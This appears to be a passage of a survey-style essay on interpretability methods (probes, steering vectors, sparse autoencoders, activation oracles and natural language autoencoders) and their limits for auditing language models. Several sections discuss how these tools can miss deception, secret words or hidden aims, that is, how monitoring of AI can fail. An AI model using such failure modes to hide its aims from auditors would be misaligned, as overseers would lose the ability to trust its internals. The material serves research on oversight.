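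In *Representation Without Control* (2026), a linear probe could read a condition from a Gemma model's activations, but adding a vector to the activations did not control the behaviour in question. The model may still have used the information, because an intervention, like a probe, can be badly chosen. The vector may point in the wrong direction, be added at the wrong layer, or be too small.

### Steering without a readable answer

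A trained probe may find less information than a model uses. *Language Models as Models of Language* describes probing as an upper bound on the relevant information a model could use, which would be true if the probe were a perfect decoder. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) tested probes on networks that count objects in pictures. In middle layers, swapping activations changed the answer even though probes could recover little about the count. The reverse happened in the final layer, where probes could read the count from activations that no longer affected the answer.

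Nadaf (2026), in *Steerable but Not Decodable*, compared steering with decoding on a larger scale, using function vectors. A function vector is the average difference between a model's activations when the prompt includes worked examples of a task and when it does not:

$$v = \mathbb{E}[h \mid \text{examples}] - \mathbb{E}[h \mid \text{no examples}], \qquad h' = h + \alpha v$$

Adding $v$, with strength $\alpha$, to the activations for a prompt without examples often gets the model to do the task. Nadaf tried this on 12 tasks, such as naming a country's capital, forming a plural or spelling a word backwards, with eight phrasings of each. The six models were the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B. At the best layer and strength, average accuracy was 82–98% for past tenses and 85–100% for plurals, but only 3–39% for spelling words backwards.

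Nadaf then looked for the correct answer in the activations without steering. The main readout was the logit lens, which applies the model's own output table to an intermediate layer as if it were the last one. It needs no training, and Nadaf counted it as successful if the answer was among the ten highest-scoring tokens in more than 10% of cases. Steering also had to be more than 10% accurate to count. Each of the 72 combinations of task and model then fell into one of four groups:

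| | Steering succeeds | Steering fails |
|---|---|---|
| Logit lens finds the answer | 58 | 3 |
| Logit lens misses the answer | 10 | 1 |

Nadaf reports 88% accuracy on capitals from steering the base Llama model at the fourth layer, but 67% in another summary of the same task. The lens found the capital at most 5.6% of the time at any layer.

Nadaf also trained small neural networks as probes, each with a shuffled control task. The probes recovered the answer in five of the ten cases that the lens had missed. On the instruction-tuned Gemma, the probe for the first letter of a word scored 91%, compared with 35% for its control and 8% for the lens. Without the controls, the probes could have seemed to recover the colours of objects too. They put the right colour in their top ten 82–88% of the time, but the controls did at least as well, because there are only a few common colours to guess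 from.

In the five remaining cases, steering worked but every readout failed. Nadaf suggests that a function vector holds an instruction, such as "name the capital", and that later layers work out the answer. This would explain why the vectors work best in early layers and turn into meaningless tokens when decoded with the output table. It would also explain why the readouts failed, since they tested for the answer, "Paris", rather than the instruction.

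The comparison also favours steering. Nadaf counted a steered response as correct if the answer appeared anywhere in a short passage, usually of up to five tokens, but the lens had to find it in the scores for the next token. Even after steering, the lens found the capital on the base Llama model at most 7.8% of the time. At the last layer, the lens is essentially the model's own output, so it should detect any answer the model is about to write. The scoring therefore probably explains part of the gap. The steered activations must also contain the vector, since Nadaf added it, and a probe trained to tell them from ordinary activations would presumably find it easily. The five cases show that three kinds of readout missed the answer, but not that the steering state was undecodable.

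### When a probe finds nothing

A probe may fail because the information is absent or because the probe is unsuitable. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, tested their probes' sensitivity before interpreting a failure. They gave Qwen3.5-4B puzzles in which it had to reason in writing about several named candidates before choosing one. They trained one probe to predict the next name and another to predict the final answer, both at the point just before the model first named a wrong candidate and before it had mentioned the right one. The model went on to answer correctly in every case they analysed.

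The probe for the next name was right 96.6% of the time, against 23.4% for guessing, while the probe for the final answer was right only 22.1% of the time, against 18.6% for guessing. Sixteen tokens before the model first named the answer in its conclusion, a probe did no better than chance at identifying it, but one token before, it was right 85.7% of the time. A researcher who trained a single probe for the answer and tested it just before the model wrote the answer might have mistaken information about the next word for a settled decision.

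Han and colleagues tested whether the low score meant that the answer was absent by adding a vector for the correct candidate to each activation and training the probe again. It scored 97.5% with the vector at full strength, 31.7% at a tenth and 24.9% at a thirtieth. The probe could therefore have detected a fairly weak signal of this kind. But the test does not rule out that the model represents the answer more weakly than the weakest added signal, or in another form. On a public set of logic puzzles, the probe did no better than chance at detecting a signal added at a tenth of full strength, so a low score there would be even weaker evidence that the answer was absent.

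A bigger probe does not necessarily work better on new examples. Han and colleagues trained four probes of increasing size on activations from before the reasoning began. Accuracy on the training examples rose from 30% to 96% because the larger probes memorised them, but accuracy on new examples stayed between 16% and 19%, about the level of guessing.

Another experiment gave the opposite result. Qwen3-8B answered multiple-choice questions, and the probe could draw on all the preceding text. The final answer was much easier to decode than the next option mentioned. Probes beat simple baselines by 63 points for the answer and 23 for the next option. When the model was wrong, the probe gave the model's answer 80% of the time and the correct one 12%, so it was decoding the model's answer, not solving the questions itself. Han and colleagues changed the model, the task and the probe together,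 so they cannot tell what reversed the result.

The new kind of probe did not train reliably on the original puzzles. Some of the probes for the next name ended with a higher training error than they started with. The simpler probe had predicted the next name almost perfectly on those puzzles, although at fewer points in the text and with the model's thinking mode off. The failure of the new probes therefore does not show that the activations lacked the name.

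*Before the Choice* (2026) describes a similar case. A model chose competently between two actions, but a probe failed to find the expected information about what would follow. Later checks showed that the probe's design had made it insensitive to the identity of the labels. A baseline that used seven features of the prompt and the model's choice, but not the activations, scored 19.5%, compared with 2% for the probe.

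### Predicting activations from properties

Ordinary probes also cannot show how much of the activity a property accounts for. Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Decodability*, reversed the direction of prediction, as neuroscientists do with encoding models. Their encoding probe predicts each activation $x$ from a set of known properties. If $\hat{x}$ is the prediction and $\bar{x}$ the average activation, the unexplained share of the variation is

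$$\text{UV} = \frac{\sum \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2}{\sum \lVert x - \bar{x} \rVert^2}$$

They then leave out one property and see how much this share rises. The other properties are still available, so the rise measures what the missing one contributes that the others don't.

In wav2vec2, a network that processes speech, ordinary probes identified the speaker with 94.5% accuracy and the speech sound with 70.3%, each at its best layer. When the method was applied to the same network, leaving out the speech sounds raised the unexplained share more than leaving out the speaker did, at every layer. The higher probe accuracy for speakers therefore doesn't show that the network mostly encodes who is talking.

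After Shen and colleagues trained the network further to identify speakers, the full set of properties explained most of the variation in the top layers, but explained hardly any once the speaker's identity was left out. Leaving out the speech sounds made almost no difference, although an ordinary probe could still decode them. In BERT, grammatical properties explained some variation that the words did not, which counts against the suspicion that probes for grammar only recognise words.

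Shen and colleagues advise comparing the rises and not reading much into the absolute size of the unexplained share, which may come partly from properties that nobody included and partly from nonlinear effects that their linear method misses. Comparisons between properties are also rough, because a property described with more numbers can explain more. When they cut their description of each word from 100 numbers to 25, its contribution in wav2vec2 fell to about 57% of its original value.

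A feature can also be important while explaining little of the variation. Suppose that one entry of an activation is 10 or −10 depending on the speaker, and another is 1 or −1 depending on whether the sound is a vowel. If the two are independent and equally balanced, the vowel distinction accounts for only 1/101 of the variation, or about 1%. But a probe could still identify vowels perfectly, and later layers could use the distinction for every word.

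### What a set of probes covers

Probing can support quite a strong claim about a property that someone has named. If a probe works on new examples and beats suitable controls, the activations carry the property in a form the probe can read. If removing the property changes the relevant behaviour, and the removal was complete and did little other damage, the model probably uses the property. The claim applies only to the layers and kinds of input the researchers tested, and it does not establish what the state means.

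Each new probe adds one named property to the list, but the probes' scores don't show which properties are missing. Several probes may also respond to the same underlying state, as the probes for service did when they picked up opinions of the food. A long list of successful probes could therefore overstate how many things the model represents and still leave out something important.

The share of variation that an encoding probe leaves unexplained can't show whether a researcher's list of represented properties is complete either. A language model computes its activations from the prompt, so a powerful enough encoding probe that received the whole prompt would predict every activation exactly. The researcher would then have a copy of the model's computation but no list of what it represents. A simpler encoding probe will usually leave some variation unexplained, and she would have to guess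 which new property might explain it.

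## Sparse dictionaries of features

A sparse autoencoder needs no list of properties in advance, so it might find ones that nobody thought to probe for. If its dictionary held everything the network represents, a researcher could search it for anything worrying. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) quotes researchers who hoped to "identify and enumerate over all features in a model", which might let them check, for instance, that the model will never lie.

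### More features than dimensions

Listing what each unit responds to is a poor way to identify what a network represents, because many units respond to several unrelated things. One explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than its activations have dimensions. A layer with 4,000-dimensional activations can have at most 4,000 mutually perpendicular directions, so if it represents more features than that, some of their directions must overlap.

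*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a review, gives an example with two features and one dimension. The network stores the single number $h = f_1 - f_2$, where each $f$ is 1 if the feature is present and 0 if it is absent. A positive number means the first feature is present, a negative number means the second is, and zero means neither is. This reading is wrong only when both features are present, because they cancel out. If each appears independently on 1% of inputs, that happens on one input in 10,000. Superposition therefore suits features that are rarely active. However rare the features are, a linear probe can explain at most half of the variation in either one, so it might understate what the network has stored.

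Overlap can also destroy information. Three features can share two dimensions if their directions lie at 120° to one another, and a simple nonlinear decoder will recover any one that is active alone. But when all three are equally active, they add up to zero, and no decoder can distinguish that from none being active.

Standard techniques such as principal component analysis return at most as many directions as there are dimensions, so they cannot give each feature in superposition its own direction. A sparse autoencoder's dictionary can contain many times more directions than there are dimensions.

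### The training objective

In the original design, a sparse autoencoder converts an activation $h$ into a list of coefficients $z$, one for each dictionary entry, and uses them to rebuild the activation as $\hat h$:

$$z = \max(0,\; Uh + b), \qquad \hat h = Dz + c, \qquad \text{loss} = \lVert h - \hat h \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i z_i$$

The columns of $D$ are the entries, and training adjusts $U$, $D$, $b$ and $c$ to make the loss small. The first term of the loss penalises reconstruction errors. The second, called the L1 penalty, penalises large coefficients, which pushes most of them to zero, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. Every entry must have length 1, because otherwise training could shrink the penalty without limit by making the entries longer and the coefficients smaller, as *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) explains.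 TopK limits the number of active entries directly, so it drops the penalty.

Suppose a layer has two dimensions and its activations take only three values: (1,0) for something blue, (0,1) for something square and (1,1) for a blue square. A dictionary with the entries (1,0) and (0,1) rebuilds all three exactly. The blue square uses both entries, each with a coefficient of 1, so its L1 penalty is 2. A third, diagonal entry of length 1, about (0.71, 0.71), rebuilds the blue square by itself with a coefficient of $\sqrt{2}$, which lowers the penalty to about 1.41. The reconstruction is perfect either way, so a dictionary with room for a third entry gets a lower loss by including one for blue squares.

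This calculation does not depend on whether the network represents a blue square as a single unit. With three colours and three shapes, a small dictionary might have six entries, one for each colour and each shape. A larger one might have nine, one for each combination, with no separate entry for "blue".

In a more extreme case, described in the review by Shi and colleagues, Makelov and colleagues used artificial data with 100 dimensions and two underlying features. A dictionary of 1,000 randomly constructed entries achieved a lower loss than the best dictionary with two entries, over a wide range of values for $\lambda$. More data would not have helped, because the comparison assumed unlimited data.

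Another problem, called absorption, appears if we change the example so that squares are always blue. The activations are then only ever (1,0) and (1,1), and the sparsest two-entry dictionary consists of (1,0) and the diagonal. The entry that appears to mean "blue" is inactive whenever the blue thing is square. Chanin and colleagues found something similar in Gemma-2-2B. One entry was active for words beginning with S, but not for the word "short", which had its own entry. When they removed the "short" entry, the model's preference for the correct first letter fell sharply. Similarly, an auditor who relied on an entry for deception could miss one kind of deception, even though the examples that activated the entry would all look right.

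*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that if two features always occur together in the data, no unsupervised reconstruction objective can reliably separate them without further assumptions. A researcher studying a language model can often write prompts in which only one of the two occurs, but only if she already suspects that there are two features.

### Dictionaries of different sizes

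Leask and colleagues tested whether sparse autoencoders find what they call canonical units, a unique and complete set of units that cannot be divided further. They trained eight autoencoders, with dictionaries of 768 to 98,304 entries, on one layer of GPT-2 small.

Moving entries from a larger dictionary into a smaller one tests whether the smaller one is complete. If an entry's direction was more than about 45° from every direction in the smaller dictionary, adding it usually improved the reconstruction. The 1,536-entry dictionary had 657 such entries, including one for the phrase "make sure", and adding them all to the 768-entry dictionary reduced its reconstruction error by almost 10%. The smaller dictionary had therefore missed some information altogether.

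A second sparse autoencoder was trained on the 49,152 directions in one dictionary to test whether the dictionary's entries could be divided. The second autoencoder had 2,304 entries and used about four of them to represent each direction. It split the entry for Albert Einstein into parts that included science, famous people, German, and words starting with a capital E. It split the entry for the Android operating system into mobile phones, operating systems and Californian cities.

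The second autoencoder accounted for only 55% of the variation in the directions. Shi and colleagues add that this test used only the directions, without checking activations or intervening. It does not establish whether the language model itself represents Einstein by combining these parts. Still, the result makes it hard to claim that the larger dictionary had reached the smallest units. Leask and colleagues advise choosing a dictionary's size to suit the task.

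### Different runs of the same training

Researchers choose a dictionary's size but usually set its starting weights at random. Paulo and Belrose trained pairs of sparse autoencoders that differed only in these starting weights. They used an algorithm to pair each entry in one dictionary with an entry in the other, making the pairs as similar as possible. They called an entry shared if the direction it used to read activations and the direction it used to rebuild them were each within about 45° of the corresponding direction of the same partner.

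Two runs on a small Pythia model, with dictionaries of about 33,000 entries, shared 42% of their entries, while two runs on Llama 3 8B, with dictionaries of about 131,000, shared 30%. Many of the unshared entries made sense. For example, one run had an entry for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its counterpart in the other run was a poor match.

Combining several runs does not quickly solve the problem. Paulo and Belrose trained nine dictionaries on the Pythia model, and about 35% of the entries in each still had no match in any of the other eight. Roughly 100,000 entries were found only once. The unmatched share fell slowly as they added runs, and the best-fitting curve levelled off above zero.

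Some dictionaries agree more than this. Leask and colleagues found that 94% of entries had a close match when they compared dictionaries of the same size. Paulo and Belrose found more agreement between smaller dictionaries, and between those trained with the L1 penalty instead of TopK. Agreement therefore tends to be highest for the small dictionaries that leave the most out.

Some of the disagreement comes from too little training data. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) compared dictionaries for Gemma-2-2B with a reference dictionary trained on 500 million tokens. A dictionary trained on 5 million tokens rebuilt activations nearly as well as the reference but closely matched only 2% of its entries. One trained on 50 million matched 29%. They prove that the differences would vanish with unlimited data if the objective had a single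 best dictionary and training always found it. The first condition is itself in doubt, and Paulo and Belrose attribute the disagreement to the failure of the second, because training can settle on many different dictionaries that are each better than any close variation.

A more reassuring explanation is that the runs capture the same information with different dictionary entries. Gerasimov and colleagues, whose work Shi and colleagues review, found that the entries that recurred between runs carried most of the information needed for reconstruction and for predicting the next word. The other entries had weak effects and mostly responded to uncommon surface details of the text, but as a group they occupied much the same part of the activation space in every run. If this holds generally, researchers can recover that part of the space reliably but should not draw strong conclusions from any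 one direction within it.

### The part left over

No sparse autoencoder rebuilds a language model's activations exactly. Researchers at Anthropic trained dictionaries of up to 34 million entries on Claude 3 Sonnet and reported that each accounted for at least 65% of the variation at one layer. They expected a full inventory of features to be orders of magnitude larger.

Shi and colleagues describe attempts to estimate whether a large enough dictionary would close the gap. For one layer of Gemma 2 9B, Engels and colleagues found that the unexplained share of the variation followed

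$$0.186 + 2.708\,n^{-0.317}$$

where $n$ is the number of entries. This gives 31% for a dictionary of 16,384 entries and 22% for one of a million, and it never falls below 18.6%. The floor is an extrapolation from the sizes they tested, and a different kind of decoder might get below it. But the remainder isn't just noise. A linear formula could predict part of it from the activation, and larger dictionaries mostly struggled with the same passages of text as smaller ones.

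As with encoding probes, the share of variation explained is a poor measure of how much the missing part matters. Braun and colleagues found that one autoencoder had 593 entries near a single direction with very high variation. Scrambling that direction barely changed the model's output, except at the first token. An autoencoder trained to preserve both the output and later activations had two entries there.

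Conversely, in a report by Gurnee and colleagues, a component that typically held 6–7% of the variation in a concept's vector had most of the effect on what a model wrote. When they swapped this component for another concept's, the new concept appeared among the model's top five answers 59% of the time, compared with 5% when they swapped everything else. Nobody seems to have replicated this result, and the component was not something an autoencoder had missed. Marks and colleagues did remove what their autoencoders had failed to reconstruct in the residual stream, and this severely disrupted a small Pythia model.

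### Features that need several dimensions

A dictionary entry is a single direction with a strength, which may be the wrong format for some features. Engels and colleagues found that several language models arrange the days of the week around one circle and the months around another. Copying just the circle from one prompt's activations into another's changed the answers almost as much as copying the whole layer. Prieto and colleagues have shown that a network can produce a circle by fitting twelve correlated one-dimensional features into fewer dimensions, so the circle may not be the basic unit.

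A sparse autoencoder could rebuild the seven points on the first circle perfectly with seven entries, one for each day. Each label would be correct, but the list would not show that Monday comes after Sunday. Bhalla and colleagues observed something like this in Llama-3.1-8B, where five kinds of autoencoder spread curved features over many more entries than the features had dimensions. To represent calendar years, most dictionaries used some entries for particular decades and others for the final digit.

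A researcher can try to reassemble the pieces by looking for entries with similar directions. Bhalla and colleagues found that this failed for colours, days and temperatures, but they could identify the groups by looking for entries that tended to be active at the same time.

### Tests against known features

When Korznikov and colleagues planted random directions in artificial activations, some autoencoders recovered almost all of them and others almost none. Features in a real network probably come in hierarchies and occur together, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso built artificial data with both properties. Some encoders with a more powerful search procedure reconstructed these activations well but recovered the features poorly, because they reduced the reconstruction error by using accidental overlaps between the true directions.

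Games provide a more natural test, because researchers know the position on the board at every move. Karvonen and colleagues studied a network trained on written records of chess games and checked whether dictionary entries could identify properties of the board:

| Method | Finding individual properties | Rebuilding the board |
|---|---|---|
| Best sparse autoencoders | 0.48 | 0.85 |
| Linear probes | 0.98 | 0.98 |
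| Sparse autoencoders on an untrained network | 0.11 | 0.01 |

A perfect score is 1. The autoencoders had clearly found something the network learned in training, but no single dictionary feature was a good match for much of what the probes could read. The probes had an advantage because they were trained on labels, and the network may also represent things that were not on the researchers' list.

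Chanin used artificial data to test one of the indirect scores that researchers apply to ordinary language models. An ideal dictionary, which contained a quarter of the true directions and gave exactly the right coefficients for them, ranked below 11 of 35 trained dictionaries on this score.

### Useful without being unique

Defenders of sparse autoencoders can accept most of this and still argue that a dictionary can be useful without being the only correct one. They learn something about the model from a feature that appears in many runs, predicts what the model will do, and changes the model's behaviour when someone adjusts it.

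An experiment by Marks and colleagues supports them. They trained a classifier on a Pythia model's activations to identify people's professions, using examples in which gender predicted the answer perfectly. The classifier learned to rely on gender. When tested on balanced data, it was right only 24% of the time for the group it handled worst. They then identified 67 dictionary entries that affected its answers. A person read them and switched off the 55 that seemed irrelevant to profession, which raised that figure to 76%. Switching off 55 random entries made no difference. Another dictionary might have divided gender differently, but the same procedure could still have worked.

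Single entries can have large effects too. Anthropic researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku 129 questions with two possible answers, and it answered all of them correctly. When they added a harmful intent to the questions, accuracy fell to 48%, and suppressing one entry associated with refusal raised it to 93%. They did not test broadly for side effects.

For a property that a researcher can already name, simpler methods often do better than dictionaries. Wu and colleagues compared ways of steering two Gemma models towards chosen concepts, scoring each from 0 to 2 for how well the text expressed the concept, followed instructions and read fluently. Asking for the concept in the prompt scored 0.89, while steering with dictionary entries scored 0.17, partly because the wrong entries were chosen. Jørgensen and Hansen later scored much higher on the same benchmark by using labelled examples to choose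 the entries, although prompting still did better.

Dictionaries have the clearest advantage when nobody knows what to look for. The Anthropic team found entries in Claude 3 Sonnet that responded to deception, flattery and flaws in computer code, and did not need to train a detector for each. Such an entry is a good reason to investigate. Failing to find one is weak evidence that the model lacks the feature, because the dictionary may have missed it, split it or merged it with something else. The person who removed gender from the classifier also knew the problem beforehand, whereas an auditor looking for a hidden aim would not.

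### Newer designs

Shi and colleagues treat the entries in a dictionary as candidates for the network's features, and find no general guarantee that any current dictionary design identifies the real ones. Theorems on recovering sparse features do not provide that guarantee, because nobody has shown that language models meet their conditions. The number of entries also does not show how many features the network has. The team that released a large public collection of dictionaries for Google's Gemma 2 models noted that many entries probably overlap.

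Some newer designs reduce particular faults. A Matryoshka autoencoder nests smaller dictionaries inside larger ones and trains each to rebuild the activations on its own, so general entries have to work without the more specific ones. On Gemma-2-2B, this cut a measure of absorption for first letters from 0.49 to 0.05 but made reconstruction slightly worse. It also imposes a hierarchy that may not exist in the model. For features that need several dimensions, Fel and colleagues have built dictionaries for vision models in which each entry is a small group of directions.

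Bushnaq and colleagues (2026) made a more radical change by decomposing the weights instead of the activations. Their method splits each weight matrix into simple components that add up to the original, and learns which components matter for each input. The others should be removable in any combination without affecting the output. This discourages needless splitting, because a component meant to matter in only one narrow context will usually distort the output when it is left in elsewhere.

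Bushnaq and colleagues tried the method on a language model with about 67 million parameters. Between about 6,500 and 7,000 components ended up in use, whether they allowed half as many as in their main experiment or four times as many. With transcoders, which are closely related to sparse autoencoders but imitate part of a layer's computation, the number in use grew with the size of the dictionary. The stable count is the best evidence so far that the number of components in use need not depend on how many a researcher allows. But it does not show that the components are the same ones each time, and the model was tiny by current standards. Bushnaq and colleagues also found combinations of supposedly unimportant components whose removal drastically changed the output, so the method had not fully identified what the model was using on those inputs.

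## Translating activations into language

Each entry in a sparse autoencoder's dictionary still needs a label. Some researchers skip the dictionary and train a language model to describe activations in sentences. A sentence can express a plan or a relation that a list of features would leave out, which is why Chalmers wanted thought logs to consist of propositions. However, the language model's description of an activation can be fluent but false.

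### Activation oracles

An activation oracle is a language model that answers questions about another model's activations. Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, built their oracles from copies of Qwen3-8B. They reserved places in the oracle's prompt, inserted one activation from the model under study into each, and added a question in ordinary English.

Oracles learn from questions whose answers researchers already know. In one example from Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, a user asks a model to build its next reply around a paradox in quantum mechanics. The oracle receives activations from the conversation and has to describe how the assistant engages the user. An auditor can later ask the oracle about things that were not in its training, which she could not do with a probe, but she has to trust that it has learned to read activations in general.

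The oracles' answers may not deserve that trust. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained oracles whose scores shifted by up to 10% when they reworded a question. They asked one about a conversation on getting past electronic locks, and it made up an explanation about memorable brand names. A question can also suggest its own answer. If an auditor asks whether a model thinks its user is Russian, the oracle may say yes because the question makes that seem plausible.

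Bersia and Gaintseva found a stranger problem. They trained models to play a word game in which each had a secret word, such as "leaf" or "moon", and could give clues but not say it. They expected that an oracle trained on one of these models would become an expert on that model. It became worse at finding the model's secret word:

| What the oracle was trained on | Named the exact word | Named it or something close |
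|---|---|---|
| The original model, with no secret | 94% | 99% |
| A model with a different secret word | 71% | 86% |
| A model with the same secret word | 35% | 51% |

These figures are for models that gave clues and whose only extra training was on the game. All the oracles did worse with models that had learned to refuse questions about the word, and the differences were smaller.

The oracles with blind spots still encoded the secret word. A linear probe could find it in their own activations, and the logit lens showed that later layers were suppressing it. Perhaps the oracles learned to ignore the word because it was present throughout training and rarely helped to answer a question. An auditor who relied on their answers would have missed the word. A probe could have found it, but only if the auditor knew which words to train the probe on.

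### How a natural language autoencoder learns

Anthropic published its natural language autoencoders (NLAs) in May 2026. They need no questions or known answers. An NLA has two parts, both made from copies of the model under study. The verbalizer is a full copy that receives an activation $h$ in place of one word of its prompt and writes a description $z$ of under 500 tokens. The reconstructor is a copy that stops at the layer the activation came from. It reads only the description and produces a vector $\hat h(z)$. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues rescale every activation to length 1 and train the two parts together to minimise the reconstruction loss,

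$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \hat h(z) \rVert^2$$

They report the result as the fraction of variance explained (FVE), which is 1 minus the unexplained share that encoding probes also measure. A reconstructor that ignored the text and always produced the average activation would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. For example, if the average squared distance from the average activation were 0.5 and the loss were 0.15, the unexplained share would be 0.15/0.5 = 0.3 and the FVE would be 0.7.

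The loss doesn't require the description to be readable. In some early experiments, the text became garbled while the reconstructions kept improving. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore use a warm start. They cut off ordinary texts at random points and ask Claude Opus 4.5 to list what a language model would be thinking about there. The verbalizer learns to produce these summaries from the activations, and the reconstructor learns the reverse. This usually gives an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4. Claude writes the summaries without seeing any activations, so the verbalizer starts out imitating Claude's guesses about what a language model would be thinking about.

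Reinforcement learning then improves the verbalizer. The verbalizer writes several descriptions of each activation, and training makes it more likely to write descriptions like those that led to the best reconstructions. A penalty for moving too far from the warm start helps keep the text readable. Meanwhile, the reconstructor learns from the new descriptions. The NLAs for three Claude models reached an FVE of 0.6 to 0.8. Training takes a lot of computation. For Google's Gemma 3 27B, it took 16 powerful chips a day and a half to raise the FVE from 0.38 to 0.71.

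Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked whether the descriptions had also become more informative, using five tests in which they already knew some of the information the activation should contain. Scores rose during training for all three Claude models, though sometimes only slightly. For example, the NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 improved from 83% to 86% on one test. A language model that read the original text would probably do well on all five tests, so they are useful for comparing stages of training but do not show that an NLA can find anything that is not already clear from the text.

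Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also checked whether the two parts had developed a private code. They reworded the descriptions, translated them into French and changed the order of their points. The reconstructions became only slightly worse, which suggests that the reconstructor relies mostly on the words' ordinary meanings.

### False claims in the descriptions

NLAs often describe things that were not in the text. For example, when Opus 4.6 read a text about Korean historical records, its NLA wrongly described the text as mentioning a particular chronicle. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about a text's general theme were more often right than claims about names or quotations, and that a claim was more likely to be true if it also appeared in the descriptions of nearby tokens. They therefore advise reading the descriptions for themes.

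They expected training to reduce false claims, because deleting a true claim from a description hurt the reconstruction more than deleting a false one. But the rate of false claims stayed about the same. When Lek, Xia and colleagues repeated the training on three open models in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (2026), the descriptions contained more unsupported claims and more writing faults as the reconstructions improved.

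Lek and colleagues also examined four NLAs that Anthropic had released for open models. They used a language model to check the NLAs' descriptions against the source text, and it rated between 76% and 93% of the claims as contradicted or unsupported. In one source text, Jonn Hart was the stage name of Di'Jonn Grizzell. An NLA from one of the researchers' own training runs gave his real name as Kristopher Ellis, and then gave two other names.

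The judge counted a claim as unsupported if the source neither stated nor implied it. Some of these claims, though not the man's name that an NLA invented, may have accurately described the model's predictions about what would come next, so the figures probably overstate how often the NLAs were wrong about the activations.

The same descriptions carried enough information for another model, which saw only a description, to pick the true continuation of the text from ten candidates at least 96% of the time. During training, the descriptions became less accurate but more informative. They got better at separating similar texts, such as "Alice lent Bob a book" and "Bob lent Alice a book".

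This is possible because the reward depends only on the reconstructed vector, so training rewards a wrong name if it brings the reconstruction closer to the activation than no name would. Lek and colleagues cite a study by Zhang and Turner in which NLAs with different warm starts reconstructed activations about equally well, although some made more plausible claims than others.

The reward can also ignore useful information. Suppose the reconstructor has to guess an activation $H$ of length 1. If $\mu$ is the average of the activations that fit the description, any guess $u$ of length 1 has an expected squared error of $2 - 2\,\mu \cdot u$. The best guess points in the same direction as $\mu$ and has an error of

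$$2 - 2\lVert \mu \rVert$$

Suppose there are four equally likely activations, pointing up, down, left and right. The description "horizontal" rules out up and down, but left and right average to zero, just as all four do. The error is 2 with or without the description, so the verbalizer gets no extra reward for it.

Lek and colleagues designed an alternative, Flow-NLA, that can reward such a description. Its reconstructor receives the activation with random noise added and uses the description to help remove the noise. If the noisy vector could have come from either "right" or "up", the word "horizontal" shows that it came from "right". In tests on three models, Flow-NLA kept much of the gain in information while limiting the growth in false claims and producing fewer writing faults. It still doesn't directly penalize false claims that help with the reconstruction.

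### What 500 tokens can hold

Even a perfectly honest verbalizer could not put everything into a short description. Suppose the model's vocabulary has $V$ tokens. The number of different texts of up to 500 tokens, including the empty one, is

$$1 + V + V^2 + \dots + V^{500} = \frac{V^{501} - 1}{V - 1} < V^{501}$$

and there are $V^{501}$ possible prompts of exactly 501 tokens. If every prompt produces a different activation, as the injectivity theorem implies for an idealised model, there are more activations than descriptions. At least two activations must therefore share a description, and the reconstructor cannot recover both from it. With a vocabulary of 128,000, an average of about 128,000 prompts would have to share each description. Allowing the verbalizer to choose among several descriptions at random would not help, because each activation would still need at least one description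 of its own.

This proves that no text code of that length is lossless for every possible prompt, but it does not show that anything important is lost. Nearly all of the $V^{501}$ prompts are gibberish. Ordinary text is so predictable that an efficient code could fit far more than 500 tokens of it into 500 tokens, although people could not read the result. The description might also lose nothing but the prompt's exact wording, which an auditor usually already has.

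The limit also comes from the length of the description, not from the use of language. A verbalizer that could write 501 tokens could quote a 501-token prompt. For Llama-3.1-8B, about 3,900 tokens would be enough to encode every digit of the final vector, but that text would be useless. The hard part is finding a description that is short enough to read and still contains what matters.

The reconstruction loss is a poor guide to what matters, because it rewards a verbalizer for mentioning whatever accounts for most of the variation. If a hidden aim barely changed the activation, leaving it out of the verbalizer's 500 tokens would add little to the loss. Rescaling the activations also removes any information stored in a vector's length, which is where some small recurrent networks store a symbol's position.

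### Identifying an activation without explaining it

In October 2026, the philosopher Kristina Šekrst and Barbara Geld raised a more basic objection in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*. A good reconstruction shows that a description contains enough information to pick out an activation, but they argue that it does not show that the description's claims about the activation are true. Similarly, a witness may describe a suspect well enough for the police to find him but be wrong about what he did.

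An NLA might describe a state that is active for words like "sorry" and "unfortunately" as the model deciding to soften bad news. The reconstructor may be able to rebuild the state from those words alone. If so, deleting the claim about softening bad news, or replacing it with a claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class, would not change the reconstruction much. An experiment that altered the state and observed the model's replies could tell these explanations apart.

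Yandoka Denamganaï tested a related prediction in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, using a released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B. The test used the NLA's reconstructor to turn each candidate description into a vector, then selected the description whose vector was closest to the real activation. This method selected the NLA's own description over descriptions of other conversations in all 320 comparisons. It also matched a description to the right activation among 40 candidates 95% of the time.

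Another model then rewrote the descriptions to make one claim false, for example by changing "trademark" to "copyright" in a description of a conversation about trademark rules. The judge preferred the original only 60.2% of the time, with a 95% confidence interval of 47% to 73%, so its choices may have been no better than chance. The altered descriptions worked as well as the originals for identifying the right activation out of 40.

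The judge was more sensitive to a description's wording than to its truth. On average, making one claim in the description false increased the angle between the reconstruction and the real activation by 0.06°. Lightly rewording the description while keeping its meaning increased the angle by 1.78°, and using a description of a different conversation increased it by 23.86°.

The 60% figure is hard to interpret because Denamganaï assumed that the NLA's original descriptions were true. Lek and colleagues' judge found that 93% of the claims made by a released NLA for the same model were contradicted or unsupported by the text. In some of Denamganaï's comparisons, the judge may therefore have been choosing between two false claims. The altered claims were also all about the conversation, so an auditor could check them by reading it. Nobody has run the same test on claims about what the model intends,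 because nobody knows the right answers.

The angles are more convincing because they show that a small change in wording hardly affects the reconstruction, whichever version is true. Training a verbalizer on reconstruction therefore does little to make it get such details right.

### Editing a description to change behaviour

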